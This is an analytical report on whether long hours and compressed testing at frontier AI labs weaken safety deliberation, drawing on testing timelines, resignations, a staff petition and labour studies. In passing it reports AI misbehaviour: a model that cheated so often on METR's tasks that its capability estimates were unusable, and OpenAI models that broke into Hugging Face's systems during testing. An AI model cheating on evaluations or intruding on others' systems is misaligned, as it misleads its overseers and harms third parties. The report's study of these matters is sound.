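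Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. None of the testing periods in the table is that long, although METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release, which would be exactly 20 working days if it kept access until then. The institute's three working days with Opus 4.6 were 15% of that minimum.

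The table shows no steady decline in testing time. METR had three times as long with GPT-5 as with GPT-4.5, only a few months after the Financial Times' report. At Anthropic the time did shrink between the last two Opus models, which came out 73 days apart. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the newer one in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, complained that even Anthropic was now releasing models every month or two and giving outsiders only days to test them. He expected that proper testing would have supported the release. Many companies disclose no testing times, so the models in the table may not be typical.

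The time a company has to consider test results also matters. METR stopped testing o1 on 9 September 2024, three days before launch. For GPT-5, it sent preliminary results six days before launch. In that time, a company could cancel a launch over an obvious danger, but probably couldn't investigate an ambiguous one.

The most concrete loss of information involved Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether models deceive people. It received one version of Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected that developing the experiments it needed would take significant time. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February without one. Giving no assessment was better than rushing one, which readers might have mistaken for evidence that the model was safe, but it left people outside the company unable to know what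 the experiments would have found.

More time would not solve every problem for outside testers. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR trusted none of its estimates. It still judged that the model was not capable enough to automate AI research, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

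METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR says the review was only to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR also thought that no pre-release test of this kind could settle whether future models might learn to hide bad behaviour, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems. An extra month of testing would not provide that access.

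### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). In a technical report the following month, the company admitted that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. According to Axios, these signals appeared weeks before the break-in (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

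People who are exhausted or hurrying to release a model would be expected to miss a warning for weeks. A rested team could also miss one if it receives hundreds of alerts and can't tell which matter. The admission doesn't show which explanation is right, and hindsight makes the right signal look more obvious than it was. Even well-rested staff may not act on a strange evaluation result if doing so isn't clearly anyone's job.

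The aftermath is some evidence that AI companies can move their release dates. OpenAI paused some of its work on models and delayed the release of its next one, Astra, while it re-examined its safety practices. In 2024 it had refused to give its safety teams extra time for GPT-4o. The obvious difference is that something had publicly gone wrong by the summer of 2026, whereas the GPT-4o testers could point only to unfinished work.

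### Burnout at Britain's AI Security Institute

Testers outside the companies can become exhausted too. On 22 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several employees of the AI Security Institute had taken leave or sought professional counselling because of psychological strain (summarised in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times by 이, 2026, *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사*). Four people blamed both intense testing before each new release and the speed at which AI was spreading and improving.

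The institute doesn't set release dates, so it can't slow down by postponing a launch. It may also have a worse schedule than the companies' own testers. A company that releases a model every ten weeks can let its staff recover for a few weeks after each release. An institute that tests models from four such companies would get a new one every two and a half weeks on average, and sometimes two at once. It could hire more people or turn down some models, but any it turned down would go without a government test.

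The report links testing schedules to people's health more directly than anything that has emerged from the companies, but the evidence is still second-hand and vague about numbers. What AI can do would probably alarm some testers even if they worked normal hours, and the people who know most about the dangers may be the most alarmed. The four people described strain, but none is quoted as saying that a test was wrong.

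### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who helped write OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, left the company after three and a half years. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), a Reuters story, summarises the argument.

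Robinson's evidence carries weight because Robinson signed the essay and saw a dozen launches. It isn't neutral, since people who resign in protest have usually lost an internal argument and want the public to take their side. OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down." The delay to Astra supports that reply, though OpenAI announced the delay after a break-in, not because testers had asked for more time.

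Robinson's word "sprints" refers to the pace of launches. OpenAI relies on "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, watching what goes wrong and strengthening the safeguards. Robinson wants standards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, where companies have to establish that something is safe before using it. Robinson would presumably object to iterative deployment even if the team worked a 40-hour week.

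### Which came first, the hours or the deadline?

In the GPT-4o case, the deadline seems to have caused the long hours. Nine 20-hour days amount to 180 hours for each tester. If the testing ran from Saturday 4 May until the eve of the launch, a team working only office hours would have had five days, or 40 hours, so banning overtime without moving the launch would have cut more than three-quarters of the testing. At ten hours a day, the same 180 hours would have taken 18 days and moved the launch to 22 May, eight days after Google's conference opened. At 40 hours a week, they would have taken four and a half weeks, slightly more than the European code's recommended minimum.

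The long hours gave the testers more time to run tests but probably left them less able to interpret the results. If tired people did the work half as well, 180 hours of testing would still be worth 90 rested ones, more than twice what office hours would have allowed. Fatigue would have cancelled the advantage only if a tired hour was worth less than a quarter of a rested one. That is unlikely with routine testing, but it might happen with the final judgement, where missing one result can spoil the whole exercise.

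Long hours may also make short deadlines possible. A manager who knows that staff will work through the night can promise a date that a company where everyone leaves at six would not consider. OpenAI's leaders presumably chose 13 May expecting the testers to finish in time, which they did. Any company would have been tempted to launch before Google's conference, but it might not have been as confident of meeting the date.

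Staff shortages are harder to separate from deadlines, because adding people and adding days both increase the time available for testing. A company with nine days left before a launch can't hire and train an evaluator, but it can postpone the launch. Over a year, hiring is probably more useful, because repeated postponement leaves the shortage in place while more models wait to be tested.

The other cases contain no good evidence about working hours. At Anthropic, the pressure came from compressed schedules and growing reliance on the model. At OpenAI, the disputes over o1 and the flattering update were about how much weight to give objections. Employees of both companies have described sprints of more than 90 hours a week before releases, but none of the accounts connects those hours to a particular safety evaluation.

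### What records would show

A company could learn a good deal by listing, for each release, the tests it planned, the tests it completed and when each result arrived. People who quietly skip a check have little reason to report it, so the list of planned tests would need to come from a plan written well before the deadline. Building entry records would show roughly how long people had been at work when they signed off a result, and the company could ask them how much they had slept, as investigators did after the Challenger accident.

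A rested team could get more revealing evidence by repeating the same evaluations after each launch, with three or four weeks to do them, and recording whether any risk rating changed. GPT-4o is a disputed example of such a change. If ratings changed more often after rushed launches than after others, time pressure would be a likely cause, unless the company had rushed the models that were hardest to test.

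One company has too few launches for this comparison to settle much. Suppose OpenAI had split the 12 launches that Robinson oversaw into six rushed and six unhurried ones, and the reruns had changed the ratings of three rushed models and one unhurried model. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about 27% of the time. Stronger evidence would require several companies to pool their results, and they have little wish to do so.

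Objections are more common than launches, so they would provide more data. A company could record who raised each one, how many days were left before launch, what answer they received and whether anything changed. Late objections would probably change fewer decisions even at a careful company, because the serious problems should have come up earlier. Someone would therefore have to review the rejected objections a few months after each launch and mark the ones that turned out to be right. If most of those had arrived in the final week, the company would know it was deciding too late.

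## Do labs with longer hours think less about risk?

Outsiders know much about working hours at only a few AI labs. Among these, the labs with the longest working weeks publish the most about risk and have the most outspoken staff. This contradicts the simplest version of the claim that long hours make people think less about risk. But the labs also differ in many other ways, and there are too few of them to isolate the effect of hours.

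### Five labs compared

The best measure for comparing safety work across labs is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks. For the July edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous abilities and protection for whistleblowers, using evidence up to 3 June.

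Disagreement among staff is harder to measure. The clearest signs are a few resignations and complaints, and a petition about the pace of AI development that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026. The table includes Z.ai as the second Chinese lab because it was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's questionnaire.

| Lab | Documented hours a week | Safety work, 2025 and 2026 | Visible disagreement among staff |
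|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 90 in some sprints; typical week unknown | Grade C+. Safety framework, detailed model reports, 186-page risk report | 546 petition signatures; one public resignation, which serving staff partly endorsed |
| OpenAI | At least 70 most weeks (one former employee); more than 90 in some sprints | Grade C. Safety framework, broad testing, outside testers | 350 signatures; Robinson's resignation |
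| xAI | Unknown | Grade F. Safety framework, but no safety report with Grok 4 | Complaints from former staff; a lawsuit; conspicuously absent from the petition |
| DeepSeek | Roughly 40 to 50 for most staff in early 2026 | Grade F. No published framework | Unknown |
| Z.ai | Unknown | Grade D−. No published framework, some safety research built into products | Unknown |

Only three labs, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, have usable evidence on both hours and safety work. LabIndex's rule-of-thumb figure is too weak to use for xAI, and nothing the 2026 visitors saw can be tied to Z.ai. Anthropic's and OpenAI's hours are too similar to rank. DeepSeek has the shortest working week of the three and the lowest safety grade, but it would have a one-in-three chance of the lowest grade even if hours and grades were unrelated.

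The grades also depend on what companies publish, so a company that thought hard about risk but published nothing would fail. DeepSeek didn't return the questionnaire meant to fill such gaps. Anthropic and OpenAI ranked high, but both got a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for preventing a catastrophe. Mistral, the only European company in the index, came last overall. The European Union's 48-hour cap applies to at least some of its staff, though how long they actually work is unknown.

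DeepSeek is the hardest case to fit with the claim that labs with longer hours think less about risk, because its researchers apparently go home at about seven and have time for questions of their own. The panel listed no safety progress for it and criticised its "passive deference to regulation". Liang Wenfeng's reported reasons for short hours don't include safety. He also wants models to help develop their successors, which is the kind of automated research that worries the petition's signatories. Researchers with spare time can think about risk, but they may prefer to think about something else. Outsiders don't know whether anyone at DeepSeek uses that time to study safety.

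### The petition

In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", staff at frontier AI labs asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They warned that AI systems able to do AI research could improve faster than people can understand or control them, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, along with Andrew Trask's comparison of the signatures with LinkedIn's employee numbers on 28 July.

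| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and its DeepMind lab | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The employee numbers presumably include salespeople and lawyers, so the share of researchers who signed is probably higher. Mowshowitz noticed that the best-known people signed at a much higher rate than the three companies' 4% average. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. People at labs with 90-hour sprints clearly still worry about danger.

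Signing the petition took little time and, at OpenAI and Anthropic, little courage. Both companies endorsed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The 1,224 original signatures should therefore not all be treated as dissent, though some signatories' statements went further than the petition. Geoff Penington of OpenAI said he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and now rather wished it were harder.

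Events also affect how much people say about risk. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a week before the petition. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the break-in had begun a wider change in how the labs think about building more powerful models safely. There is no sign that anyone's hours changed that week.

Comparing signatures across companies can't show whether long hours suppress concern, because the companies attract different people. Suppose 30% of the staff at an overworked, safety-minded lab are worried enough to speak up, against 2% at a rested lab whose founder cares mainly about low prices. If exhaustion kept two-thirds of the worried people at the first lab silent, 10% of its staff would still speak up, and it would look five times as thoughtful as the rested lab.

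### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first", believing that any rival would be less careful.

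Staff describe similar sprints at both companies, so working hours don't easily explain the difference Coxon saw. His comparison deserves some weight because he had worked at both, though he spent only four months at Anthropic. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) summarises a WIRED interview in which he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" of the two. He told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but feared it would, because companies under pressure to race "skip steps in the oversight process". He blamed competition, which companies with shorter hours also face.

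Coxon also told WIRED that colleagues describe the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity". Anyone who believes this has a strong reason to work at weekends, so fear of AI may lengthen the hours at Anthropic. The same lab would then have the longest weeks and the most worried staff, even if tiredness made everyone there think less clearly.

Two senior Anthropic researchers agreed with parts of Coxon's statement while still working there. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making models behave as intended), estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

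If Marks is right, the most worried people may also work the longest weeks, since the *Wall Street Journal*'s figure of 80 to 100 hours was for top researchers and executives. Senior people also know more about what unreleased models can do, and that alone could explain their worry.

An alarming estimate doesn't prove careful thought, either. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Hubinger's number is a personal guess about something unprecedented and that many serious researchers put the risk far lower. The number is also close to the typical answer in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, cited by Nolan, which was a 10% chance that people lose control of advanced AI and that this leads to extinction or something similarly severe.

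### Fears about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described models far more powerful than any on sale, which many employees no longer thought the companies could safely release. Some wanted to keep such models for internal use, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones.

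People at Anthropic and OpenAI, two companies known for long hours, were arguing about whether to build something at all, which is the most basic kind of deliberation. But the sources are a small sample of the roughly 16,000 employees the two companies had on LinkedIn in July, and a reporter looking for fears about safety will mostly hear from people who have them. Nobody knows how many of their colleagues were too busy to take part.

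The report also contains some evidence that objections don't reach executives. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, which is hard to reconcile with Marks's view that concern rises with seniority. Both could be true if executives are frightened of AI in general but hear little about particular problems. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed out that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security work.

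### Former staff of xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the best candidate for a lab that hurries and ignores risk. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 with no safety report, as Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025) describes. By February 2026 it had lost half of its founders, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Musk attributed some of the departures to a reorganisation meant to "improve speed of execution".

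Two former employees gave The Verge another explanation, in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*. One called safety at xAI "a dead org", and the other said there was no safety work there. The second also said Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as censorship, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. The panel behind the AI Safety Index later found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, whose rank in the index fell from fourth to seventh in about half a year.

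These accounts support the claim only if xAI's staff worked very long hours and those hours caused the neglect. The hours are undocumented, and the former employees describe a choice by the owner, who could have made the same choice with a rested team. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former engineer who is suing xAI, alleges the company fired him in September 2025, before he was due to give its leaders a presentation about safety. If that is true, he had found time to think about risk and was fired for raising it.

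Few people say they left an AI company to have time to think. Jimmy Ba, a departing xAI founder, came close when he wrote of wanting to "recalibrate" on the big picture, The Verge reported. Vahid Kazemi, who also left, found it boring that every lab was building the same thing and wanted more room for creativity. Neither blamed long hours. Coxon did urge researchers to consider whether to "put your head down" because AI is coming anyway, so he seems to think that staying busy can be a way to avoid the question.

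### Do people speak up only when they leave?

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI don't think less about risk despite the longer hours. Hubinger and Marks posted under their own names, and more than a thousand people signed the petition while employed. Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. At xAI, the public complaints have come from people who had already left.

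Current and former employees tend to say different things, however. Hubinger called the danger enormous and added that his employer was trying its best. Coxon and David Robinson, who had overseen OpenAI's safety reports, had already resigned when they criticised how the companies behave. The employees who told Mills that their executives were out of touch did not give their names. It seems acceptable at these labs to say publicly that AI might kill everyone, but riskier to say that one's own boss is handling the danger badly.

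Money and contracts explain part of this. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer gained from raising the company's valuation. Nolan reported that Anthropic was then preparing to go public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion. An employee with a few years' shares had far more to lose than Coxon by upsetting investors. The safety panel criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that bars criticism of the company. Employees may be quiet because they are tired, contented or legally bound, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

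### What visitors heard in Chinese labs

Nathan Lambert toured Chinese labs in spring 2026 and asked researchers about the economic effects of AI, its long-term social risks and how models ought to behave. He wrote in Interconnects that far fewer researchers there than in America had developed opinions on these questions or wanted to influence the answers, and that they saw their role as building the best model. Even in long conversations with fluent English speakers, the questions seemed to strike people as a "category error". One researcher answered with the writer Dan Wang's idea that engineers run China and lawyers run America.

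Lambert counts this partly as an advantage, because the students at these labs are free of the "philosophical chatter" that can distract scientists. In an interview with Grace Shao, he added that younger people have fewer family duties and habits, so they can keep more of a language model's vast detail in mind (Shao, in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*). This comes closer than anything from xAI to the idea that work crowds out reflection, since people absorbed in training runs have little attention left for society. But people can be that absorbed without working 72 hours a week, and Lambert didn't record which labs had the longest days.

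Several other explanations fit what he heard equally well:

- **Their jobs are narrow.** Many of these researchers are doctoral students on internships of one or two years, and their average age is in the mid-twenties, according to Interconnected. Lambert told Shao that American mentors also tell junior staff to enjoy being free of office politics. Asking an intern about mass unemployment may reveal what interns do more than what the company thinks.
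- **Other people were listening.** Lambert said that two to four communications or operations staff usually sat in, and more at a large company such as Alibaba. Some researchers had their managers in the room. The companies wanted to impress Western audiences and chose whom the visitors met. Lambert thought an American company would do much the same with a senior executive.
- **Political opinions carry risks.** Lambert first put the reticence down to humility. He corrected the post on 7 May, writing that these scientists had grown up in a system that doesn't encourage debate about how society should change. Someone who has views on AI and unemployment may sensibly keep them from a foreigner who writes a newsletter.
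- **They are following others.** Lambert described Chinese labs as trying to match what American companies had already shown to be possible. If a model resembles one that has been on sale for six months, its makers can watch what happened to the first one. The lab in front can't.

The anonymous reader who disputed Lambert's picture of friendly rivalry between Chinese labs was also more critical than Lambert on this point. In a reply on Interconnects, the reader wrote that superintelligence needs people mature enough to take responsibility for it, but that a "pure engineering mindset" and power often overwhelm broader perspectives. If the reader really works at one of the labs, at least one person there has thought about the question and feels safer answering it anonymously.

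American researchers also get more practice at discussing risk. Lambert noted that China has no equivalent of the huge podcasts that turn American scientists into celebrities. Researchers who are often asked about the end of the world will develop fluent answers, which can sound well considered even when they aren't. A better test would be to give researchers in both countries the same anonymous written survey, with questions about risk and about their hours. Even then, we would learn little about the companies' decisions. The safety panel criticised Z.ai for leaving the biggest risks to government guidance, and a researcher there who worried privately would still work for a company with no published safety framework.

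### Worrying is not the same as having time

Most of the evidence against the claim, from the petition to the resignations, is evidence of worry, and staff at a frontier lab can be worried without having the time or authority to do anything about it.

The people in charge at OpenAI had thought about the danger and carried on, mainly because they did not believe any single company could safely stop. On a Sunday in early September 2026, Pachocki published his essay calling it absurd to race forward at all costs. Two days later the company told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, then its best public model (Nolan). The AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain dangers. The labs did this as concern about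 risk was growing, and it is not obvious that shorter hours would have changed either trend.

Concern about risk sometimes changes a decision. OpenAI delayed Astra in August because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It released the model in early September, less than four weeks after news of the delay. Anthropic concluded in its August report that it didn't need to pause if it followed the safeguards in the report. The same report described an unreleased system, "Model 2", which staff already used heavily for coding and other work (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). An engineer might therefore rely all day on a model they worry about.

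How much time people have to act on their concerns also depends on whether doing so is their job. In February 2026, OpenAI broke up its mission alignment team, which was meant to ensure that very advanced AI benefits everyone, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). The team's former head, Joshua Achiam, signed the petition in July. Staff at a company that disbands such a team may be just as concerned about risk, but fewer of them are paid to work on it full time. The rest may have to think about it after their other work, and long hours would leave them less time to do so.

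In a statement for the petition, Micah Carroll of OpenAI expected new models every couple of weeks, each making misuse or misbehaviour more harmful, and feared that safety work would not keep up. If a small team needs three weeks to understand what is strange about each model, and a new one arrives every two, it will have examined only 17 of 26 after a year. The team could keep up by working 60 hours a week instead of 40, provided its members weren't too tired to notice strange behaviour.

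### What else differs between the labs

Anthropic presents itself as the company most concerned about safety, and people who share that concern are more likely to apply. Its staff would probably report more worry in a survey than xAI's, whatever hours they worked. Leaders' attitudes matter too. Amodei signed the petition himself, while a former employee of Musk's says he treats safety as censorship.

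Money and size affect how much a lab can publish. If every lab put 5% of its staff on safety, DeepSeek, with about 200 people, would have ten safety staff, and Anthropic would have about 280, based on LinkedIn's headcount. Ten people could think carefully about risk but would struggle to write 186-page reports. American labs also publish more because legal deadlines are approaching in the United States and the European Union. The panel thought these deadlines were prompting companies to expand their safety frameworks.

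Five companies with at least four such differences between them are too few to isolate the effect of hours. Comparing people within one company would work better because they share the same mission and the same boss. Anthropic could anonymously ask its staff how many hours they worked last month, how long they spent discussing whether a project was safe, and whether they had held back an objection for lack of time. The third question matters most, because people who think the next two years will decide everything may both work the longest weeks and talk most about danger.

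## What happens when hours are cut or time is protected?

The most direct way to test whether long hours harm deliberation is to shorten them and see whether decisions improve. No AI company has published such a trial, but hospitals have run several. Studies of factories and offices give some idea of how much output a company would lose, which is usually its main worry.

### Shells and phone calls

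Early in the First World War, men in British munitions factories commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week. In 1915 the government set up a committee to advise on fatigue and hours. Its investigators took output figures from the factories' own wage records, so the workers didn't know they were being studied. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) reanalysed these records, which include 122 weekly observations of four groups of workers, mostly women, whose average weeks ranged from 24 to 72.5 hours.

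Below 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Beyond that, each extra hour added less than the one before, and after about 63 hours output fell. The totals below are an index of parts made, calculated from Pencavel's estimated slopes and assuming output is exactly proportional to hours up to 49.

| Hours worked per week | Weekly output | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5,040 | 126 |
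| 48 | 6,050 | 126 |
| 56 | 6,840 | 122 |
| 63 | 7,060 | 112 |
| 70 | 6,830 | 98 |

Going from 48 hours to 56 raised output by 13%. Another 14 hours on top of that added nothing.

Pencavel counted only time spent working, not meals, so his findings are less damning for 996 than they look. Someone on a 996 schedule who takes two hours a day for meals works 60 hours a week. That is close to the point where output peaks, and by his estimate they produce 39% more than they would in 40 hours. The evidence counts more heavily against companies like Cognition, which expects more than 80 hours a week, longer than any week in Pencavel's data.

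Weeks that included Sunday work also produced about 10% less than weeks with the same number of hours and a free Sunday. When Pencavel allowed for this, the peak in output moved from 63 hours to 68, so part of the loss in the longest weeks came from the missing day of rest. A 996 schedule keeps that day, but 997 and the seven-day weeks some founders ask for do not. Pencavel (2016), in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, added that a long week also lowers output the week after, because people have had too little time to recover. A company that judges a sprint only by output during the sprint misses this later loss.

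The exact peak is uncertain, since few of the weeks were longer than 60 hours and Pencavel got 64 or 67 hours with simpler equations. It also depends on the job. Among 43 women who did what an investigator considered the hardest work in shell-making, output rose up to 63 hours a week with no clear slowdown. People who fell ill from overwork dropped out of the records, which makes long weeks look less harmful than they were. Patriotism may also have kept tired people going.

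More recently, Collewet and Sauermann (2017), in *Working hours and productivity*, compared the same Dutch call-centre agents on days and weeks when central schedulers gave them more or fewer hours. Calls took longer as hours rose. soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?* puts the result, for 332 agents, at about 0.9% more calls for each 1% more hours, so an agent who worked 10% longer would handle about 9% more calls.

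These agents averaged under 18 hours a week, so overwork in the usual sense can't explain the slowdown. Pencavel found no such loss in weeks below 49 hours, but the estimate for those weeks was too imprecise to rule out a small one. Neither study assigned hours at random.

Neither paper gives a threshold for research. Investigators could count shells and calls, but nobody can count good ideas by the week. IZA, the German labour institute that published early versions of both papers, notes that most of the evidence on hours and performance comes from old factory records or from health care. A tired munitions worker might spoil one part, but a tired researcher who starts the wrong experiment can waste days of computing time, as DeepSeek's founder argued. But a researcher who holds an entire problem in mind is hard to replace with two people who each work half the hours. Returns in research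 could therefore start to shrink before or after 49 hours. It seems likely that they do shrink at some point, because researchers get tired too.

Companies may not find the threshold on their own. The wartime committee knew of no employer who had shortened hours and wanted to return to longer ones. Pencavel quotes the economist John Hicks, who believed it had "never entered the heads of most employers" that workers could maintain output in a shorter week.

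### Hospital doctors

Hospital trials are the best evidence on hours and mistakes, because researchers assigned doctors to schedules at random or switched units between schedules. In 2004, Christopher Landrigan and colleagues compared two schedules for interns, doctors in their first year after medical school, in intensive care units in Boston. On the traditional schedule, interns regularly worked shifts of 24 hours or more and about 85 hours a week. The new schedule eliminated those shifts and cut the week to about 65 hours. Interns slept almost six hours more each week on the new schedule, and their lapses of attention at night fell by more than half. Interns on the traditional schedule made serious errors 36% more often.

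Sleep rose by about 18 minutes for each hour of work cut, well above the 10 minutes that Biddle and Hamermesh found in ordinary surveys. The overnight shifts probably explain much of the difference. An AI company might therefore increase sleep more by ending all-nighters than by cutting an hour from every evening.

*Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* reports that Landrigan's team studied 20 interns, too few to show whether patients came to less harm, though the figures suggested they did. *Healthy working time arrangements for healthcare personnel and patients* describes a trial in which a hospital cut the week from 56 hours to 48 for some of its 19 doctors. Those doctors made fewer errors in more than 400 patient records and slept half an hour more a day, though the extra sleep could be due to chance. In another trial, 47 doctors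 worked shifts of 12, 16 or 24 hours, with no significant difference in harm to patients, but a trial that small would detect only a very large effect.

Surveys cover many more doctors but rely on self-reports. *Burnout and fatigue amongst internal medicine residents* cites a study that followed more than 4,800 doctors in training over eight years. They reported more errors when they worked over 48 hours a week, and the risk doubled above 60. The 48-hour figure is close to Pencavel's threshold, but researchers may have chosen it because it is a common legal limit. Exhausted doctors may also remember their mistakes more vividly.

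Two much larger American trials seemed to contradict Landrigan's result. FIRST, published in 2016, assigned 117 surgical training programmes either to the standard limits on shift length and rest or to a flexible policy without them. Under the flexible policy, 9.1% of patients died or had serious complications, compared with 9.0% under the standard limits. In iCOMPARE, which covered 63 internal medicine programmes, dropping the limits did not raise deaths within 30 days by more than the small margin the researchers had set beforehand.

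Both trials kept a cap of 80 hours a week in every programme, so they compared ways of arranging long weeks and did not test shorter ones. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* reports that Basner and colleagues, who measured sleep in iCOMPARE, found no difference in interns' chronic sleep loss or alertness between the two schedules, so comparing the schedules can't show how tiredness affects patients.

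Patient deaths are also a blunt measure of a tired intern's mistakes, because a nurse or senior doctor often catches the mistakes. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* argues that readers should separate errors with no consequence from real harm. That rule is sensible for deciding how hospitals should run, but it fits AI companies less well. A safety evaluation is one of the checks meant to catch other people's errors, so a mistake in one is less likely to be noticed.

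In 2020, ROSTERS, a trial in six paediatric intensive care units that Landrigan also led, found that doctors whose shifts lasted at most 16 hours made more serious errors than doctors who worked 24 hours or longer. *Formal guidelines from an expert panel* gives the relative risk as 1.53. The shorter shifts led to more errors even though Rahman and colleagues found that doctors in the trial were less sleepy and had fewer lapses of attention on them.

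The likely reason is workload. Doctors on the shorter shifts had 8.8 patients on average, compared with 6.7 on the long ones, because the units had not added enough doctors to cover the missing hours. When the researchers adjusted for patients per doctor, the difference in errors disappeared. This doesn't prove workload was the cause, since nobody assigned patient numbers at random and shorter shifts also mean more handovers, when information can get lost. Errors fell at one hospital, stayed about the same at two and rose at three.

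The 2004 trial had avoided this problem by sharing the work among four interns instead of three. Four interns working 65 hours a week cover about as many hours as three working 85.

The same arithmetic applies to a safety team. Suppose five testers have a week to read 1,500 transcripts of a model's behaviour. If each works 60 hours, they can spend 12 minutes on each transcript. If the company bans weekend work and cuts their hours to 40, but keeps the same workload and deadline, they have eight minutes. They will be more alert but may still miss more problems. To get back to 12 minutes, the company would need two or three more testers, 500 fewer transcripts or an extra half a week.

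### Nights off and four-day weeks

*Making Time Off Predictable and Required* (2009), by Leslie Perlow and Jessica Porter of Harvard Business School, describes experiments at the Boston Consulting Group, whose consultants expected to be reachable at any hour. In one, each consultant on a team had to take one evening off a week, agreed in advance, with no work or email after six. Some resisted, fearing it would harm their careers or push work into the weekend. After several months, teams with the evenings off were more satisfied with their jobs and more likely to see a future at the firm than other teams.

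Making the time off compulsory for everyone probably mattered. Landers and colleagues found that law associates were reluctant to cut their hours alone, and the consultants Erin Reid studied were penalized for openly asking to work less. When the whole team has assigned nights off, nobody has to ask for time off or stands out for taking it.

The effect most relevant to deliberation came mainly from weekly meetings rather than rest. Consultants had to cover for each other, so the teams met to discuss how the work was going and what could wait. People raised problems there that they would otherwise have dealt with alone late at night. But the study covered only one firm, and the consultants knew about the experiment and rated their own work. The weekly meetings might also have helped without the evenings off.

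There is more evidence on four-day weeks. In *Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being* (2025), Wen Fan and colleagues followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries through six-month trials with no cut in pay. Burnout fell, and job satisfaction and health improved, compared with 285 employees at 12 companies that kept their usual week. Better sleep, less fatigue and employees' higher ratings of their own ability to do their jobs accounted for part of the improvement. Unlike the hospitals in ROSTERS, the companies tried to reduce the workload along with the hours. They spent some weeks before the trial reorganising their work, for example by dropping meetings.

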